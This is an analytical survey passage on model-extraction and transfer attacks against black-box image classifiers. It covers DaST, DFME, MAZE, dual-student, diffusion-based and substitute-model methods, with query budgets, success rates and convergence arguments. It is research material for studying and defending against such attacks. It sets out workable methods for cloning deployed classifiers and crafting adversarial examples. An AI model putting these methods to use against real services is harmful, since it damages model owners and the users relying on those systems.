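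The other term is the label-control loss. Without it, the generator might produce images from only a few classes, and the shadow model would learn nothing about the rest. DaST therefore picks a class $n$ at random for each image and sends the noise through a branch of the generator reserved for that class. The loss is the cross-entropy between the shadow model's output and $n$.

Zhou and colleagues wanted images that the target assigns to class $n$. Training the generator for that would require the target's gradient, so they used the shadow model in the target's place and relied on the two becoming more alike. Early in training, however, the two can still disagree. If $n$ is "3", an image that the shadow model classifies as "3" and the target classifies as "8" does well on both terms of the loss. The classes are then balanced according to the shadow model's labels but not according to the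 target's, which are the labels used for training.

The disagreement term also depends on the target, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they differentiate it. Treating the target's answer as a constant, the obvious shortcut, can push the generator the wrong way. Suppose an image is a single number $x$, the target's score is $3x$ and the shadow model's is $2x$. At $x = 1$ the scores differ by 1, and the gap widens as $x$ grows. With the target's score held at 3, the calculated gap is $|3 - 2x|$, which widens as $x$ falls. Moving to 0.9 increases the calculated gap to 1.2 but reduces the real gap to 0.9.

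DaST still worked well on MNIST when the target returned probabilities. The table gives untargeted success rates for four white-box attacks on the finished shadow model. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained a network of the same design on the target's own 60,000 training images, without queries:

| White-box attack | Trained on real images, no queries | DaST, soft labels | DaST, hard labels |
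|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 59.72% | 69.76% | 35.74% |
| BIM | 85.70% | 96.36% | 64.61% |
| PGD | 37.93% | 53.99% | 23.22% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 23.34% | 27.35% | 18.16% |

The target's answers on invented images helped the attacker more than the real training set did with soft labels, but less with hard labels. The choice of white-box attack mattered even more than the choice of training data, partly because the attacks changed the images by different amounts. The average $L_2$ length of the change was about 4.8 for BIM, 4.0 for PGD and under 3 for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

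### Estimating the target's gradient from queries

DFME, by Truong and colleagues, estimates the gradient that DaST lacks. Its loss is the $L_1$ distance between logits, which did better than the alternatives in their tests. With $v$ for the target's logits and $s$ for the shadow model's, the gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \sum_i |v_i - s_i| = \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(v_i - s_i)\,(\nabla_x v_i - \nabla_x s_i)$$

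Backpropagation gives $\nabla_x s_i$ but not $\nabla_x v_i$. DFME instead measures how the whole loss $L$ changes when the image moves a short distance $h$ in a random direction $u$. This is zeroth-order gradient estimation by forward differences:

$$\hat{\nabla}_x L = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} N \, \frac{L(x + h u_j) - L(x)}{h} \, u_j$$

Here $m is the number of directions and $N$ is the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. DFME estimates the gradient with respect to the image because the generator has millions of weights, too many to probe in this way. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the estimate from the image to the weights, as in AdvGAN.

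Truong and colleagues normally estimated the gradient using a single random direction and a step of 0.001, so the estimate points along that direction or its opposite, whichever raises the loss. In 3,072 dimensions, its cosine with the true gradient is typically about 0.02. When the researchers randomly reversed the estimate half the time, the copy of their CIFAR-10 classifier never exceeded 20% accuracy, compared with 88.1% without the reversals. The generator can evidently learn from very poor estimates, provided that their cosine with the true gradient tends to be positive.

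Extra directions improve the estimate but use up queries. Each generator update takes $m + 1$ queries per image, and DFME makes five shadow-model updates for each one, at one query per image. The shadow model's share of the queries is therefore

$$r = \frac{5}{5 + (m + 1)}$$

DFME uses 71% of its queries to train the shadow model when it estimates gradients along one random direction, and 31% when it uses ten. It needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one or three directions, and 20 million with ten, so training for longer with less accurate gradients was more efficient.

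The full budget was 2 million queries for SVHN and 20 million for CIFAR-10. With batches of 256 images, 20 million queries are enough for about 11,000 rounds. Another 10 million raised the accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.9%. These budgets don't include the queries used to choose settings such as the learning rate, and Truong and colleagues warn that the accuracy may be sensitive to these settings. An attacker who tried five settings on CIFAR-10, using the full 20 million queries for each, would need 100 million queries.

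### The dispute over MAZE

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) developed much the same game in *MAZE* at about the same time. MAZE trains both networks with the KL divergence and estimates gradients from ten directions. It also stores every image the shadow model has trained on, with the target's answer, and keeps retraining the shadow model on these pairs. This "experience replay" needs no extra queries and raised the shadow models' accuracy by 7.3% on average. AdvGAN's formula doesn't include replay. MetaDFME (2025) addresses forgetting by changing how the generator learns.

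Kariyappa and colleagues report that they used 30 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.26% accuracy, and that their copy reached 89.85%. Truong and colleagues could not reproduce this result. They worked from the paper because Kariyappa's group declined to share its code, and their best copy reached 45.6%. They came much closer on SVHN, with 91.1% against the published 94.32%.

The comparison on CIFAR-10 used 20 million queries, and Kariyappa and colleagues needed 30 million to get past 90% of the target's accuracy. The two groups also attacked different networks. These differences could explain part of the gap, but hardly all 44 percentage points. The groups also disagree about the number of directions. On CIFAR-10, MAZE did worse with fewer than ten, while DFME did best with one or three. Either the different losses change how many directions the generator needs, or one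 of the implementations depends on a detail that its paper leaves out.

Kariyappa and colleagues also replaced the estimated gradients with the target's true gradients, to measure how much the estimation errors reduced the copies' accuracy. The true gradients improved accuracy by 3.8% on average with 1.25 to 20 million queries, depending on the data set, but made a negligible difference with 30 million.

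Giving the attacker 100 images from the target's training set helped far more. In this variant, called MAZE-PD, an additional network pushes the generator to make images that resemble them, much like AdvGAN's discriminator. The number of queries needed to reach 90% of the target's accuracy fell from 30 million to 10 million on CIFAR-10, and from 30 million to 1.25 million on a set of German traffic signs. Most of the queries in the data-free attack thus seem to be needed because the attacker doesn't know what the inputs look like.

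### A second student in place of the estimate

Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, avoid the estimate altogether. They train two shadow models, $f_1$ and $f_2$, on the target's answers to the same images, and train the generator to make the two disagree. The attacker owns both models, so backpropagation gives the exact gradient of this objective. The triangle inequality connects it to the original one:

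$$\|f_1(x) - f_2(x)\| \;\le\; \|f_1(x) - b(x)\| + \|f_2(x) - b(x)\|$$

If the two shadow models' logits for a class differ by 2, their errors must add up to at least 2. But their errors can be large even when the models agree. If the target's logit is 1 and both shadow models give 3, their errors add up to 4 while their disagreement is zero. The generator cannot find mistakes that the two models share.

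Generator updates no longer need queries, so each round takes five queries per image instead of DFME's seven. The method also suits hard labels. With hard labels, DFME's estimate would contain almost no information about the target, because a step of 0.001 almost never changes the target's top class. This is one reason to hide the probabilities as a defence. On CIFAR-10, with 20 million queries, the copies reached 91.3% accuracy with soft labels and 78.7% with hard ones, compared with 88.1% and 68.4% for DFME. But these tests averaged the outputs of the two shadow models, which often improves accuracy by itself.

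For the attack tests, Beetham and colleagues used only the more accurate of the two. They also tested DFME's copies, which Truong and colleagues had judged by accuracy alone. The table shows how often PGD examples made on each model fooled a CIFAR-10 target, with changes of at most 3/255 per pixel:

| Model used to make the examples | Soft labels, untargeted | Soft labels, targeted | Hard labels, untargeted | Hard labels, targeted |
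|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 83.6% | 52.0% | 54.7% | 31.5% |
| Dual students | 91.0% | 62.0% | 62.2% | 33.4% |
| DFMS | 82.0% | 52.6% | 72.4% | 40.0% |

White-box attacks on the target succeeded 96.8% of the time when untargeted and 76.3% when targeted. Attacks transferred from a network trained on the target's training data, without queries, succeeded 55.0% and 28.3% of the time. With soft labels, the dual students closed most of the gap between this ordinary transfer attack and the white-box one.

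DFMS, the strongest method with hard labels, trains its generator to imitate artificial pictures of coloured shapes and to cover all the classes evenly, as classified by the shadow model, without rewarding disagreement. Its lead with hard labels was larger on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Its copy reached 35.8% accuracy there, compared with 9.8% for the dual students and 6.9% for DFME. Covering all the classes seems to matter more than finding disagreements when there are many classes and the target returns only hard labels.

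All these methods assume that the attacker knows how many classes there are. Beetham and colleagues also tried dropping this assumption, adding an output to the shadow models whenever the target returned a new label. With hard labels on CIFAR-10, the copy still reached 74.95% accuracy.

### Searching for the shadow model's architecture

In *Delving into Data*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021) keep DaST's single shadow model but try to give it better training data. They add a network that learns to recover the noise and the class from each synthetic image, so the generator has to use both. They also alter each synthetic image with PGD, a white-box attack, run against the shadow model, and train the shadow model on the target's outputs for both the original and altered images. This second change is the closest data-free counterpart to AdvGAN's updates, with PGD in place of AdvGAN's generator.

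Against a VGG-16 target on CIFAR-10, their PGD examples succeeded 42.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for DaST. But the original DaST study had reported 56.1% for the same attack and pair of architectures. *DST* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include several of the same researchers, then compared the two methods using a larger shadow model. DaST did slightly better against VGG-16 in that test, with 56.3% against 53.9%. The ranking evidently depends on the shadow model's architecture and other settings, so small differences between these methods mean little.

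DST chooses the shadow model's architecture during training. It starts with a residual network, in which a shortcut around each block of layers makes the block optional. A small gate at each block averages the incoming features, computes a weighted sum and turns the result into 0 (skip the block) or 1 (keep it). The gates' weights are trained with the rest of the shadow model, so the attacker doesn't have to train many networks to find a good one.

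The loss also compares the distances between the answers in a batch, so that when the target gives two images nearly the same probabilities, the shadow model is trained to do so too. With this loss but no gates, the attack's success rate against an AlexNet target on MNIST ranged from 47.8% to 59.4%, depending on which of four residual networks served as the shadow model. With gates, it ranged from 68.8% to 70.5%. The gates skipped 92% of the blocks in the largest network, so most of its capacity was unnecessary for copying a digit classifier.

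Wang, Qian and colleagues also attacked the Azure tutorial model that DaST had used. MAZE, DaST and the full version of DST had similar success rates, but the number of queries used in training differed widely:

| Method | BIM success rate | Training queries |
|---|---|---|
| MAZE | 94.0% | 30 million |
| DaST | 92.5% | 20 million |
| DST without distance loss or gates | 70.3% | 30 million |
| DST with distance loss only | 83.2% | 13 million |
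| DST in full | 95.0% | 9 million |

Even the best of these needs millions of queries to copy a simple digit classifier.

### Images from a pre-trained diffusion model

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Stable Diffusion is a public diffusion model trained on a very large collection of captioned images. An attacker who knows the names of the target's classes can prompt it with "a photo of a frog" instead of training a generator.

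Shao, Meng and colleagues (2023) found in *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* that such images varied too much. They included drawings, text and close-ups, and for some classes the target assigned fewer than 10% of the images to the intended class. Shao and colleagues therefore send each image to the target twice, once with slight noise added, and keep those whose answers hardly change. On CIFAR-10, finding ten such images per class took 389 queries with soft labels. The method then alters Stable Diffusion's internal codes for these images, for example by shifting one code or blending two, and trains the shadow model on new images generated from the altered codes.

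The paper describes the selected images as likely members of the target's training set, which can't be literally true because Stable Diffusion has just generated them. The noise test more plausibly picks images far from the target's decision boundaries.

On CIFAR-100, the full method achieved a BIM success rate of 97.6%, compared with 60.9% using images generated from the class names alone and 65.5% when training on the selected images without altering their codes. On CIFAR-10, the method reached about 90% with roughly 200,000 queries, while DST needed more than 9 million for a fairly good result. Shao and colleagues also compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 queries each, but one of their DST figures, 54.93%, is identical to the one in the original DST paper, so they may not have re-run DST with the smaller budget.

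The 2025 study *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* uses plain prompts and adds a training stage before the first query. The shadow model first trains on 200,000 generated images, each labeled with the class named in its prompt. On CIFAR-10, this stage alone gave the shadow model 80.6% accuracy. The attacker then sends some of the images to the target, once each, and trains the shadow model further on the answers. Increasing the number of queries from 10,000 to 200,000 raised accuracy only from 84.2% to 87.8%, but it raised the success rate of untargeted BIM from 68.79% to 99.32%.

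This rise was probably measured with soft labels. At 150,000 queries, the study's success rates were 98.68% with soft labels and 70.79% with hard ones. The rise also shows that querying the target matters far more for attack success than for accuracy. Before any queries, success peaked within the first five passes through the images and then declined, while accuracy kept improving.

The exact numbers may be unreliable. All six soft-label success rates for CIFAR-100 are exactly one percentage point higher than those for CIFAR-10, and the study's six figures for DFME show the same gap. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence and suggests an error in the table. The results also conflict with those of Shao and colleagues, who found that images from plain prompts worked much less well.

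The comparison also understates what jointly trained generators can do. With 5,000 queries, the study's copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 81.5% and DFME's was no better than guessing, but DFME's usual settings allow fewer than three rounds of training with that many queries. Even 150,000 queries allow only 84 rounds. In that test, DFME's BIM success rate was 20.2%, whereas Beetham and colleagues got 83.6% from DFME with 20 million queries, a smaller perturbation budget and PGD instead of BIM.

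### Whether joint training still earns its cost

An attacker probably doesn't need to train a generator jointly with the shadow model for photographs of everyday objects with known class names. A jointly trained generator uses millions of queries to learn what useful images look like, and Stable Diffusion already has most of this information. MAZE-PD supports this conclusion, since 100 real images were enough to eliminate most of the queries on some data sets. Individual figures are uncertain, but not enough to cancel a ten- or hundredfold difference in the number of queries.

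Joint training makes more sense when no public model can generate suitable inputs or when the attacker doesn't know the classes. Truong and colleagues had such cases in mind, and argued that the most valuable classifiers are often those trained on rare data. But they and the other researchers tested their methods on digits, house numbers, clothing, traffic signs and small photographs, for which public images are plentiful. It is still unknown how well a generator that starts from noise would copy a classifier trained on rare data, such as unusual medical scans. The CIFAR-100 results are discouraging, because even with soft labels and 20 million queries, the dual students reached only 45.3% accuracy, compared with the target's 78.0%.

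A diffusion model could supply the ordinary images that AdvGAN assumes the attacker has, but it would not replace AdvGAN's own updates, which give the shadow model the target's answers on altered images. The diffusion studies train only on unaltered synthetic images and then use standard white-box attacks. Their high success rates suggest that a shadow model can do without the target's answers on altered images if it has enough varied images to learn from, but neither study tests whether adding those answers would further reduce the number of queries.

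## Whether the alternating training converges

In alternating training, each network's update changes the loss that the other network is trained to lower. Updating the generator changes the altered images, and with them the data that the shadow model must fit. Refitting the shadow model changes its outputs, which the generator's misclassification loss depends on. A step that improves one network can therefore undo progress in the other. In ordinary training, the loss is fixed, so gradient descent with small enough steps keeps lowering it until the gradient is close to zero.

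A very simple game shows what can go wrong. One player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The balance point is $x = y = 0$. If both take gradient steps of size $\alpha$ at the same time, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \alpha x_t$$

and $x^2 + y^2$ grows by a factor of $1 + \alpha^2$ at every step. The players circle the balance point and drift away from it. If they move in turn, they stop drifting away but keep circling. According to *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025), the standard method fails to converge on every game of this bilinear type.

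In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi (2026) connects such cycling to the lack of a single quantity that improves at every step. The paper also proves that finding a point that both players' gradient steps leave unchanged is PPAD-hard in general, so probably no efficient method works for all such games, though particular games may still be easy.

These results concern models trained directly against each other, such as the generator and the shadow model in DFME. AdvGAN's generator and discriminator are also trained this way, but its shadow model is trained only to match the target's outputs. If the shadow model became a perfect copy, refitting would no longer change it, and its part of the generator's loss would stay fixed. AdvGAN's training could therefore settle, but nothing guarantees that it will.

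### A loop that never settles

An extension of the earlier number-line example shows both oscillation and a remedy. As before, the target's boundary is at 4, the attacker starts with the points 1 and 5, and the generator moves the point at 1 to a position 0.1 past the midpoint between the two closest points with different labels.

Suppose the attacker retrains the shadow model from scratch in every round. The table compares training on 1, 5 and only the generator's latest output with training on all its outputs so far:

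| Round | Output, if only the latest is kept | Output, if all are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.10 (fails) | 3.10 (fails) |
| 2 | 4.15 (succeeds) | 4.15 (succeeds) |
| 3 | 2.68 (fails) | 3.73 (fails) |
| 4 | 3.94 (fails) | 4.04 (succeeds) |
| 5 | 4.57 (succeeds) | 3.98 (fails) |
| 6 | 2.88 (fails) | 4.11 (succeeds) |
| 7 | 4.04 (succeeds) | 4.11 (succeeds) |
| 8 | 2.62 (fails) | 4.11 (succeeds) |

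If the loop keeps only the latest output, it never settles. After a failed output $g$, the next output is $(g+5)/2 + 0.1$. This equals $g$ only when $g$ is 5.2, but an output of 5.2 would have succeeded. After a successful output $g$, the next output is $(1+g)/2 + 0.1$. This equals $g$ only when $g$ is 1.2, which would have failed. If the loop keeps all outputs, the boundary approaches 4 and the generator stops moving. In AdvGAN, training continues from the previous weights, which should make the swings smaller.

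### Uneven progress, forgetting and collapse

When MalGAN was trained against a random forest, the detection rate went up and down on its way to nearly zero. Hu and Tan attribute this to the usual instability of GAN training, but they show the curve for only one detector. Any attacker with real inputs can keep the best epoch, as Hu and Tan did, so moderate instability requires extra queries but need not make the attack fail.

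Forgetting is better documented in the data-free methods. Truong and colleagues point out that an ordinary GAN's generator learns to imitate a fixed set of data, while theirs learns to produce inputs on which the copy and the target currently disagree. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting and Distribution Mismatch in Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Data* (2021) explains that once the student network fits one batch of synthetic inputs, the disagreement there disappears and the generator moves to a new region. The student then trains on that region and can forget what it learned in the old one. In the paper's two-dimensional example with three classes, training on the third epoch's synthetic points made the student forget the green class.

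Training the student more in each round doesn't necessarily help. *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (2019) updates the student several times for each generator update, but warns that too many updates bias the student, because the generated inputs may not be useful. Too few updates leave it poorly fitted, so the attacker has to find a suitable ratio of student to generator updates by experiment.

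A generator can also collapse, meaning it produces nearly the same output whatever its input. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* shows images from the generators of DFME and a later method, DisGUIDE, and attributes their similar noisy patterns to collapse when data are scarce. But the study used small query budgets, so DFME's generator may instead have been untrained.

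An attack that alters real inputs can succeed even when its generator lacks variety. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) derives the best generator against two-class linear classifiers under an $L_\infty$ budget. This generator adds the same perturbation to every input of a class. It may fool the target very well, but its queries give the shadow model little information about other regions of the input space.

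### How MetaDFME steadies the generator

Instability does more harm when the attacker has no real data, because they can't test the copy to decide when to stop. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* illustrates this with DisGUIDE, which uses two shadow models much as the dual-student method does. On CIFAR-10, the copy was 51.43% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% accurate after 8.8 million. The paper attributes the instability to the shift in the generated images at each generator update, and its method, MetaDFME, is meant to reduce that shift.

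MetaDFME keeps a base generator with weights $\theta$. In each round, it copies the base and trains the copy for two small steps to produce images on which the shadow models disagree, spread evenly over the classes. The adapted copy, with weights $\hat\theta$, makes the images for the queries. The base then moves part of the way towards it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + s\,(\hat\theta - \theta)$$

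With $s = 1$, the base would become the adapted copy, as in ordinary training. With a smaller $s$, it changes slowly and tends to retain what the adapted generators have in common. The shadow models learn from the new images and from a memory of up to a million earlier ones, using hard labels. DisGUIDE had a memory of the same size, so the comparison mainly tests the change to the generator. The table shows the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 in each quarter of the attack, with 95% confidence intervals:

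| Queries so far | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2.5 million | 41.90% ± 3.48 | 54.39% ± 5.50 |
| 2.5–5 million | 61.20% ± 2.01 | 76.37% ± 0.46 |
| 5–7.5 million | 73.40% ± 0.80 | 81.52% ± 0.25 |
| 7.5–10 million | 80.94% ± 0.73 | 82.95% ± 0.35 |

MetaDFME learned faster and was steadier after the first quarter. The researchers suggest that it fluctuated more at the start because the generator was still searching for common patterns. The table shows that the two accuracies quoted as an example of DisGUIDE's instability are 22 and 7 percentage points below the average for their quarter, so they aren't typical stopping points.

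The intervals show the uncertainty of each average, which is smaller than the variation in accuracy an attacker would face by stopping at random. The researchers tested accuracy every 200 rounds, or about 49 times per quarter. If they calculated the intervals in the usual way, the standard deviation of accuracy across tests in the last quarter was about 2.6 points for DisGUIDE and 1.3 for MetaDFME. MetaDFME's smaller variation is a real improvement, but neither method was very unstable by then.

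Final accuracy was 85.24% for MetaDFME and 81.82% for DisGUIDE. MetaDFME happened to finish above its own recent average, and its lead over the last quarter of training was only 2 points. The lead was about 9 points on CIFAR-100 and 10 on MNIST, but only 0.3 on SVHN. The benefit also depends on tuning the number of adaptation steps. On CIFAR-10, final accuracy was 81.00% with one step and 83.22% with five.

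The set-up may matter even more. In this study, DFME's copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 59.09% accuracy with 30 million queries, whereas Truong and colleagues had reported 88.1% with 20 million. One possible reason is that this study didn't rescale the target's images to the generator's output range, on the grounds that an attacker wouldn't know the right scale. The study measured only accuracy, so it is unclear whether a steadier copy produces better adversarial examples.

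### The guarantee in Contract And Conquer

*Contract And Conquer* proves a guarantee for a simpler loop. It attacks one image $x$ and has no generator. Let $\delta$ be the largest change allowed to any pixel, $z_j$ the altered image in round $j$, and $z_0 = x$. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker trains the shadow model on all the images labelled so far.
2. A short gradient attack on the shadow model finds an adversarial example $z_j$ in the current search region.
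3. The attacker sends $z_j$ to the target and stops if the target gives the same wrong answer as the shadow model.
4. Otherwise, the attacker adds $z_j$ and the target's answer to the training data. The next search region is the part of the original region within a distance $\rho_j$ of $z_j$.

The distance shrinks by a factor $t$, which is less than 1:

$$\rho_j = t \, \|z_j - z_{j-1}\|_\infty$$

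The distance between consecutive attempts must therefore shrink at every step. The first attempt is at most $\delta$ from the original image, so attempts $j-1$ and $j$ are at most $t^{\,j-1}\delta$ apart.

Lemma 3.4 makes three assumptions. The shadow model must give every training image the target's label, with a lead of more than $2\varepsilon$ over the next most probable class. Its probabilities must change smoothly, so that changing every pixel by at most $r$ changes no probability by more than $\gamma r$. Finally, the attack on the shadow model must succeed in every round. The attack then finds an adversarial example for the target within $n - 1$ rounds, where $n - 1$ is the smallest whole number for which

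$$t^{\,n-1}\delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad n - 1 \ge \frac{\ln(\delta\gamma/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/t)}$$

Suppose, for contradiction, that the target has classified every attempt correctly, as $y$, and that the latest attempt $z_j$ is less than $\varepsilon/\gamma$ from $z_{j-1}$. The shadow model has trained on $z_{j-1}$ with the label $y$, so it gives $y$ a probability there more than $2\varepsilon$ above that of any other class. Between the two images, the probability of $y$ falls by less than $\varepsilon$ and that of any other class rises by less than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, if $y$ had 0.60 and another class 0.38 at $z_{j-1}$, $y$ would still have more than 0.50 at $z_j$ and the other class less than 0.48. The shadow model must therefore classify $z_j$ as $y$ too. But $z_j$ fools the shadow model by assumption, so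 if the two attempts are this close, the target must already have misclassified $z_{j-1}$.

The proof doesn't quite match the stopping rule. If the shadow model labels an altered image of a cat "dog" and the target labels it "fox", the algorithm as written continues. An attacker who wants any wrong answer could stop there, because the target is already wrong.

### What the bound is worth

With the paper's settings of $t = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.125$, and illustrative values of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 10$, the bound is $\ln(12.5)/\ln(1/0.99) = 251.3$, so 252 rounds are enough. The table shows how it changes:

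| Shrinking factor $t$ | Smoothness bound $\gamma$ | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 252 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 481 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 |

A shadow model that is ten times as sensitive needs fewer than twice as many rounds. In the last row, the guarantee of success in four rounds comes from choosing a smaller $t$, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker fools the shadow model in every round. A smaller $t$ makes that harder because it shrinks the search region faster.

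If the target has no adversarial example within the budget, every query returns $y$, and by the argument above, the shadow model can't be fooled in round 253, so the assumption must eventually fail. The lemma therefore means that either the attacker fools the target within 252 rounds or the attack on the shadow model fails by round 253. The second outcome doesn't prove that the target is robust, because by then the search covers only changes of about 0.01 per pixel around the last attempt. The target may still have an adversarial example elsewhere in the original region.

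The researchers call their assumptions practically verifiable. An attacker can check in each round whether the shadow model was fooled, but can't know in advance that it always will be. The researchers leave weakening this assumption to future work. The smoothness bound raises a similar problem, since $\gamma$ must hold for every shadow model the attacker will train. The researchers use layers with bounded gradients, but that alone doesn't give one bound for all of these models.

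The lemma doesn't explain the attack's perfect success rate in the paper's ImageNet tests either. Those tests allowed 500 queries, and about 300 were used for the initial training data, which left too few for 252 rounds. For one target, the most altered pixel also changed by 0.153 on average, more than the stated limit of 0.125, so at least some examples lay outside the region in the lemma.

### Theory for a generator that serves a whole data set

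The proof requires successive attempts on the same image to get closer together. With a generator, an update that helps with one image can move the output for another far from its previous value. The attacker could confine the attempts on each image to a shrinking region, but the generator might then be unable to fool the shadow model on all of them. The shadow model would also have to fit every altered image by a clear margin. Even then, the proof would cover only images that the attacker had already sent to the target, whereas a generator is meant to handle new ones without queries.

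*Synthetic data generation method for data-free knowledge distillation in regression neural networks* (2023) notes a similar difference. Small enough gradient steps applied directly to a synthetic input are sure to improve it, but the researchers could not see how a generator would offer the same guarantee.

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, do give a theorem for a generator trained on a whole data set, but only against a frozen classifier. It bounds how far the generator's average attack loss falls short of the best possible:

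$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{L}{2}\eta^2 + \frac{g^2}{2\mu}$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the loss's gradient changes, $\eta$ measures how closely the best generator can match the ideal perturbations, and $g$ is the size of the remaining training gradient. The constant $\mu$ comes from the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which the gradient is small only when the generator is close to optimal.

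The first term is wrong when the best perturbation lies at the edge of the budget, as it often does. Suppose the loss equals the perturbation, a single number of at most 0.3. The gradient is constant, so $L = 0$ and the first term is zero. But a generator that outputs 0.29 instead of 0.3 gives a loss 0.01 below the maximum. The bound needs an extra term proportional to $\eta$. Even a corrected bound would not cover joint training, because the classifier changes too. The PL condition does not guarantee convergence for two opponents either, as the title of *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) states.

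Bose and colleagues train both a generator and the classifier it attacks, without querying a target. The classifier learns the correct labels of the altered inputs. They prove that this game has an equilibrium if the loss is convex, the generator can be any function that keeps its changes within the budget, and the set of possible classifiers is convex. Networks with a fixed architecture don't form a convex set, and the researchers leave open whether gradient training would reach the equilibrium. Their setup also differs from shadow-model training because a shadow model learns the target's answers instead of the true labels.

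Research on "performative prediction" comes closer to the shadow model's situation because it studies models whose use changes the data they will later train on, such as a credit model that leads applicants to change their behaviour. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges. The data must shift only slightly when the model changes, and the loss must be strongly convex in the model's weights, which it isn't for ordinary neural networks.

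Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, do not require the loss to be convex in the weights, but they limit more strictly how much the data can shift when the model changes. They measure the shift with the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is infinite if the new data include points that were previously impossible. A generator without random inputs, applied to a fixed set of images, creates such points whenever an update changes its outputs even slightly, so their theorem doesn't apply. They also show that training can cycle under a weaker limit. In their example, all the data sit at one point that moves with the model, and successive slopes, after rescaling, satisfy $s_{t+1} s_t = 3.75$. A slope that starts at 1.5 alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 forever, although one that starts at about 1.94 would stay there.

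Keeping old data helps in theory as well as in the number-line example. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) finds that retraining on data from earlier rounds improves convergence to a stable model. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, provide a related guarantee for systems that imitate an expert, such as a program that learns to steer a car in a racing game. Their method, DAgger, adds the expert's answers from every round to one growing training set. Let $\ell_i(f)$ be the error of a model $f$ on the data from round $i$. For strongly convex losses, the models $f_1, \dots, f_N$ satisfy

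$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(f_i) - \min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(f) \le \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0$$

Here $\gamma_N$ is the average regret, unrelated to the smoothness bound above. The inequality holds even if an opponent chooses the data after seeing each model, as a generator does. If some single copy would fit the target well in all rounds, then in at least one round the shadow model must fit the target nearly as well on the images made to fool it. If the generator fools the shadow model on 95% of images in that round, and the target disagrees with the shadow model on 10%, then the target must give the same wrong answer as the shadow model on at least 85%.

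This argument covers a generator trained on a whole data set, but it doesn't extend to new images, and it assumes that the generator can fool the shadow model. It also requires a strongly convex loss, so for neural networks it is only an analogy. AdvGAN and MalGAN, as published, don't keep the generator's earlier outputs, so they lack the growing training set that the argument depends on.

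## Comparison with attacks that rely on transfer

Joint training costs queries and tuning, and an attacker can save much of this by making adversarial examples on some other classifier and relying on transfer. The alternatives differ in what the attacker sends to the target beforehand:

| Approach | What the attacker sends to the target in preparation | Where the gradients come from |
|---|---|---|
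| Public model | Nothing | A model that someone else trained for a similar task |
| Query-trained substitute | Inputs that help to make the copy accurate | The finished copy |
| Joint training | Ordinary inputs and the generator's altered ones | A copy that changes along with the generator |

AdvGAN's static distillation is a case of the query-trained substitute, and only its dynamic version counts as joint training.

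### Papernot's substitute attack

The best-known attack with a query-trained substitute is the one that Papernot and colleagues published in 2016. It needs only hard labels and has five steps:

1. The attacker collects a few representative inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. The attacker chooses an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. The attacker queries the target for the label of each input in the set.
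4. The attacker trains the substitute on the labelled set.
5. For every input in the set, the attacker adds a new one a short distance away, then returns to step 3.

Step 5 uses the substitute's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each output changes with each pixel. The attacker takes the row for the class that the target chose and moves every pixel by $\lambda$ in the direction of its sign:

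$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho$$

Here $S_\rho$ is the set in round $\rho$, $F$ is the substitute and $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the target's label for $x$. The researchers mostly used $\lambda = 0.1$. They reasoned that the attacker needs more labels in the directions where the output varies. When they queried the target with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

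When $\lambda$ is positive, the step raises the substitute's score for the image's current label, so it tends to move the image away from the decision boundary, whereas AdvGAN's generator pushes images across it. Papernot and colleagues found that reversing the sign of $\lambda$ from time to time raised the agreement between a substitute and a neural-network target from 78.0% to 89.3% after nine rounds. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push images out of the valid pixel range, where clipping cancels the change. The reversed steps also move images towards the boundary, where labels are more informative, which may explain part of the gain.

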